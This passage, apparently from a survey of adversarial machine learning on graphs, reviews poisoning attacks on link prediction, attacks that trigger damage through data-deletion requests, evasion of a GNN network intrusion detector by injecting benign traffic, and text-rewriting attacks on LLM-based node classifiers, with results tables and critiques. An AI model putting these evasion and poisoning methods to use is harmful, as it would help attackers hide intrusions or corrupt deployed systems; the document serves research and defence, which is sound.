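where $Y_t$ is 1 if the target link exists and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the predicted probability of a link. The weight $w$ compensates for the rarity of links, since unlinked pairs outnumber linked ones by almost 700 to one on Cora. Metattack has to guess the labels of the test nodes, but this attacker can read $Y_t$ directly from the graph.

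The attacker trains a surrogate VGAE on the clean graph, adds up the attack loss over all training epochs, and takes the gradient of the total with respect to the adjacency matrix. The attack goes through the node pairs in order of gradient size, adding a missing link if the gradient is positive and removing an existing one if it is negative, until the budget runs out. Metattack retrains its surrogate after every flip. This attack chooses all its flips from a single gradient, which takes far less computation but prevents it from adjusting later flips to the effects of earlier ones.

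The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded when the attacker changed 1% of the links. Each attempt aimed either to hide an existing link or to make the model predict a false one.

| Attack | Hide, Cora | Hide, Citeseer | Hide, PubMed | Create, Cora | Create, Citeseer | Create, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| DICE | 30 | 35 | 35 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
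| PGD | 35 | 40 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Metattack | 35 | 40 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| Li and colleagues | 45 | 45 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The new attack is not clearly better than Metattack at hiding links. On Cora it succeeded nine times and Metattack seven, and on PubMed they tied. It has a much larger lead at creating false links. Li and colleagues compare this with social life, where making a new connection is easier than breaking an old one.

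A simpler explanation may be that the published algorithm doesn't stop the attacker from adding the target link itself to the training graph. A VGAE learns to reproduce its training graph, so it would then tend to predict that link without any subtle poisoning. The budget of 1% of the links is also generous for a single prediction, allowing about 50 changes on Cora and 440 on PubMed. When the attacker instead aimed to lower accuracy over a whole set of test links, the new attack beat the others only slightly.

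### Attacks through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company erase their data. If the company has already trained a model on the data, the thorough response is to retrain the model without it. Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the trained weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced.

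Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, exploit this adjustment. The attacker adds fake nodes to a graph, waits for the operator to train a GNN on it, and then asks the operator to delete them. The model works normally until the operator grants the request.

This attacker can see the graph but not the model or its predictions, and knows only that the operator uses a GNN and some form of unlearning. The attacker can't alter links between other people's accounts and can only request the deletion of accounts they control. Attackers in earlier work on unlearning in image classifiers had more freedom, since some of them requested the deletion of images that were never in the training set.

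To plan the attack, Zhang and colleagues approximate unlearning with one gradient step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{un}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{kept}}-\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{deleted}}\right).$$

The step lowers the loss on the labelled nodes that remain and raises it on the deleted ones. To a first approximation, it changes the loss on the test nodes by

$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{kept}}+\eta\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{test}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{deleted}}.$$

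The last term is large and positive when the fake nodes and the test nodes pull the weights in the same direction. Such fake nodes do little harm during training and may even help. Forgetting them pushes the weights the other way, so the model also gets worse at classifying the genuine nodes.

The attacker adjusts the fake nodes' features and links together to increase the test loss after unlearning. A surrogate GCN predicts labels for the test nodes, much as in Meta-Self. Zhang and colleagues, however, cite Metattack and Nettack only as earlier poisoning attacks. A penalty discourages fake nodes that would also make the model fail when the operator deletes genuine nodes. The links stay fractional during the search, after which each fake node keeps its five strongest links.

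The experiments train on 90% of the nodes, so they have far more labels than the usual benchmarks. The fake nodes are all labelled and make up 5% of the graph. Cora gets about 135 fake papers, and roughly one fake link for every eight real ones. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) with three unlearning methods. GIF and CEU estimate how the weights would have differed without the deleted data, while gradient ascent directly increases the loss on that data. The last column gives the accuracy when the fake nodes have random features, links and labels.

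| Unlearning method | Graph | Before deletion | After deletion | After deletion, random fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | Cora | 81.6 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| GIF | Citeseer | 73.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 |
| GIF | PubMed | 83.5 | 24.4 | 77.8 |
| CEU | Cora | 79.0 | 58.0 | 82.4 |
| CEU | Citeseer | 72.7 | 22.8 | 73.2 |
| CEU | PubMed | 81.0 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Gradient ascent | Cora | 82.6 | 47.9 | 51.7 |
| Gradient ascent | Citeseer | 73.5 | 41.4 | 46.1 |
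| Gradient ascent | PubMed | 82.8 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

The design of the fake nodes clearly matters with GIF, because deleting random fake nodes does little or no damage. With gradient ascent, deleting random fake nodes does nearly as much damage as deleting optimised ones, so most of the damage comes from the fragility of the unlearning method. Using gradient ascent to delete ordinary nodes from a graph with no fake nodes lowered accuracy on Cora by less than three points.

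The attack is also not perfectly hidden on Cora. Before any deletion, the fake nodes lowered the accuracy of the GCN later unlearned with GIF from 85.0% to 81.6%. There was no such loss on Citeseer, where the penalty for damage from genuine deletions raised the F1 score after such a deletion from 65% to 73%, close to the score before the deletion.

An operator who retrains from scratch would escape this attack, since removing the fake nodes restores the original graph. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the attack against unlearning methods that retrain only on the part of the graph that contained the deleted nodes.

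### Adding traffic to a monitored network

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for malicious activity. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, each node is a network endpoint and each edge is a flow, a record of one exchange's duration, byte count and other statistics. The detector uses E-GraphSAGE, a version of GraphSAGE that classifies edges as benign or malicious.

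The attacker has compromised a machine inside the network and wants to hide its activity. The monitoring equipment records every flow, so the attacker can't delete edges or rewrite other machines' records, and can only generate more traffic. The attacker has no access to the training data or the detector's output, so it can't carry out a poisoning attack or check whether an evasion attack is working.

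Three attacks remain, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2024. A compromised machine can send harmless traffic to random machines, send malicious traffic to random machines, or add new endpoints to the graph. None of these involves searching for the best edges. Restricting attackers to additions doesn't make robustness easier to prove, because randomised smoothing gives its weakest guarantees against added edges.

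The paper credits Gosch and colleagues with showing that adversarial training can work for GNNs, but its defence uses a simpler form. The detector trains for 100 epochs on clean traffic, then for another 100 on clean traffic plus copies of benign flows whose endpoints have been swapped for nodes with very few connections. The flow statistics stay the same, so each copy still describes plausible traffic. The number of copies rises every 20 epochs. Unlike the examples in ordinary adversarial training, the altered flows don't depend on the current model, so they take little computation to produce but are probably less challenging for the detector.

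The tests cover five botnets and eight other kinds of attack, each with its own detector. Adding harmless traffic reduced detection the most. The clearest case is the Menti botnet, where the ordinary detector found every malicious flow in clean data but an average of only 2.7% once the attacker added harmless flows. The attacks added between 1 and 20 flows, and given that average, even one added flow must have cut detection to below 14%. The hardened detector averaged 92.6%.

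That is the best of the 13 results, and the gains for other threats were smaller. Extra malicious traffic was less effective because large amounts of it created patterns the detector could recognise. Adding endpoints had little effect until the attacker added more than 100. Hardening didn't reduce performance on clean traffic, where the average F1 score rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on the botnet data and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the rest.

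These results show that a GNN can fail against an attacker who knows very little and cannot edit existing records. The evidence for the defence is narrower, because the training examples and the most damaging attack both add benign flows between existing nodes, and the study included no attack designed against the hardened detector.

### Graphs whose nodes carry text

Most studies of citation graphs reduce each paper to a list of words. A text-attributed graph keeps the full text, which a language model can turn into features for a GNN or read directly. An attacker can then change the text as well as the links.

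*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary GNNs, GNNs with built-in defences, and classifiers based on large language models. Its ten datasets include citation graphs, Wikipedia pages, social networks and online shops. The GNNs get their features from RoBERTa, a text encoder, and the language-model classifiers build on Mistral-7B. One of these classifiers, SFT-neighbor, learns to classify a node from a prompt containing its text and information about its neighbours. Another, LLaGA, feeds graph embeddings into the language model.

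The comparison pairs poisoning with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning, following Gosch and colleagues' warning about memorised graphs. In the evasion tests, the attacker changes 20% of the edges using PGD or, on larger graphs, a greedy version of PR-BCD. In the poisoning tests, a heuristic similar to DICE changes 30% of the edges. The language model GPT-4o-mini rewrites the text of 40% of the test nodes or 80% of the training nodes so that it no longer fits their class or their neighbours. Another attack changes both text and structure by injecting nodes with generated text.

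The main finding is that models that resist changes to links tend to be vulnerable to changes in text, and vice versa. Under evasion attacks, SFT-neighbor and GNNGuard were among the most robust to changes in structure but lost much of their advantage when the attacker rewrote the text. Plain GCNs and GATs showed the opposite pattern.

GNNGuard's filter can make it less robust than a GCN when an attacker changes a node's text instead of its links. Suppose an attacker rewrites the abstract of a theory paper so that it appears to be about neural networks. GNNGuard compares the new text with that of the paper's genuine neighbours, finds little similarity and discards those neighbours, so it relies mainly on the false text. A GCN still averages over the neighbours, which can outweigh the false text. GNNGuard has the advantage when the attacker adds false links, because the text it uses to filter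 them is genuine.

The trade-off also depends on the data. On PubMed, where the text alone is highly informative, neighbours add little accuracy, and structure attacks do little damage to models that rely mostly on text. On two product graphs from online shops, neighbours add much more accuracy, and the same models lose more of it when the attacker changes the links.

Language-model classifiers were especially vulnerable to poisoned text. On Citeseer, rewriting 80% of the training texts lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs. In the transductive setting, a GNN can still use the unaltered text of a node's neighbours.

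These conclusions are based mainly on average ranks, which don't show how much the models differ in performance. The main structure attacks also use a GCN surrogate with simple word features and don't adapt to GNNGuard's filter.

Lei and colleagues found that attacks on text also transfer poorly. TextFooler, which replaces individual words while trying to preserve meaning, left a GCN with 57.3% accuracy on Cora when attacker and victim used the same text encoder. Accuracy was 87.4% when the victim used RoBERTa and 85.3% when it used simple word features. Lei and colleagues therefore chose full rewrites, which are more reliable but much easier to notice. If a rewrite changes the topic of a paper's entire abstract, it has arguably changed the paper's class too.

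They left Metattack out of the main comparison because it can't handle the larger graphs and weakens when the operator uses a validation set. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) in their check.

| Graph | Attack | Clean | Attacked, no validation | Attacked, with validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | DICE-like heuristic | 82.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| Cora | Metattack | 82.9 | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| Citeseer | DICE-like heuristic | 71.7 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
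| Citeseer | Metattack | 71.7 | 62.0 | 68.8 |

The heuristic is much stronger on Cora, but Metattack is stronger on Citeseer, so the case for leaving Metattack out depends more on its limited scale than on its strength. Validation helps against both attacks. Unlike plain DICE, the heuristic favours edges that touch training nodes, and Metattack mostly changes these edges too.

To reduce the trade-off, Lei and colleagues trained a language model, SFT-auto, to detect tampering before it classifies. Some of its training examples use text from a node of another class and are labelled "attacked". Others have no text, so the model has to rely on the neighbours. At test time, SFT-auto ignores a node's text if it looks false. If the text looks genuine but differs from that of more than half the neighbours, the model keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbours.

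SFT-auto was more evenly robust than the other models. A GCN trained for the same task was far worse at detecting false text. However, SFT-auto trains on text that clearly belongs to another class, and the main text attack produces the same kind of text. An attacker who knows this could write subtler text.

### Problems with a known answer

For most graphs, nobody can be sure that an altered node still belongs to its old class. Some discrete problems avoid this difficulty because their right answers are mathematically determined. Geisler, who led the work on PR-BCD, is also the first author of *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which studies neural networks that solve two such problems. The paper uses adversarial changes to generate instances that are hard for a particular solver, and cites Nettack and Dai and colleagues' attack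 as earlier research on adversarial robustness in graphs.

One of the problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one true term. For example,

$$(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor y)\land(\lnot y\lor z)$$

is satisfiable, because setting $y$ and $z$ to true satisfies every clause. Deleting a clause or adding another term to one can't change that. An attacker who knows this solution can also remove terms, as long as every clause keeps one that the solution makes true. If a formula is unsatisfiable, adding clauses can never make it satisfiable.

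A formula is easy to write as a graph, with a node for each clause and each term and an edge wherever a term occurs in a clause. Adding a term to a clause inserts an edge, and the attacker knows in advance that the right answer stays the same, so any change in the solver's output from right to wrong is a solver error.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here a change can alter the solution in a predictable way. Suppose the shortest tour has length $L$ and the attacker adds a city $Z$. Every new tour visits $Z$ between some pair of cities $A$ and $B$. Removing $Z$ from it leaves a tour of the old cities, which has length at least $L$. Every new tour therefore has a length of at least

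$$L+\min_{A,B}\left(c_{AZ}+c_{ZB}-c_{AB}\right),$$

where $c$ is the distance between two cities. The expression in brackets is the detour needed to visit $Z$ on the way from $A$ to $B$. If the pair with the smallest detour is already adjacent in the old shortest tour, inserting $Z$ between them reaches this bound, so the result is the new shortest tour.

For example, four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have a shortest tour of length 4. Suppose the attacker adds a city 0.1 outside the middle of one side. Visiting it between the two nearest corners adds about 0.02 to the tour, while visiting it between any other two corners adds at least about 0.30. The attacker therefore knows, without solving the larger problem, that the new shortest tour has length about 4.02.

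Dai and colleagues had a similar advantage in their component-counting test. Satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem are much harder to solve from scratch, so changes with a predictable effect are more valuable there. Such changes also remove the need for a small budget, since the right answer can still be known after a large change.

### Exchange with image and language research

Graph researchers adopted adaptive testing from image research. Xu and colleagues chose which edges to change by relaxing the discrete choices and then projecting back, and later attacks on language models' input tokens used the same idea.
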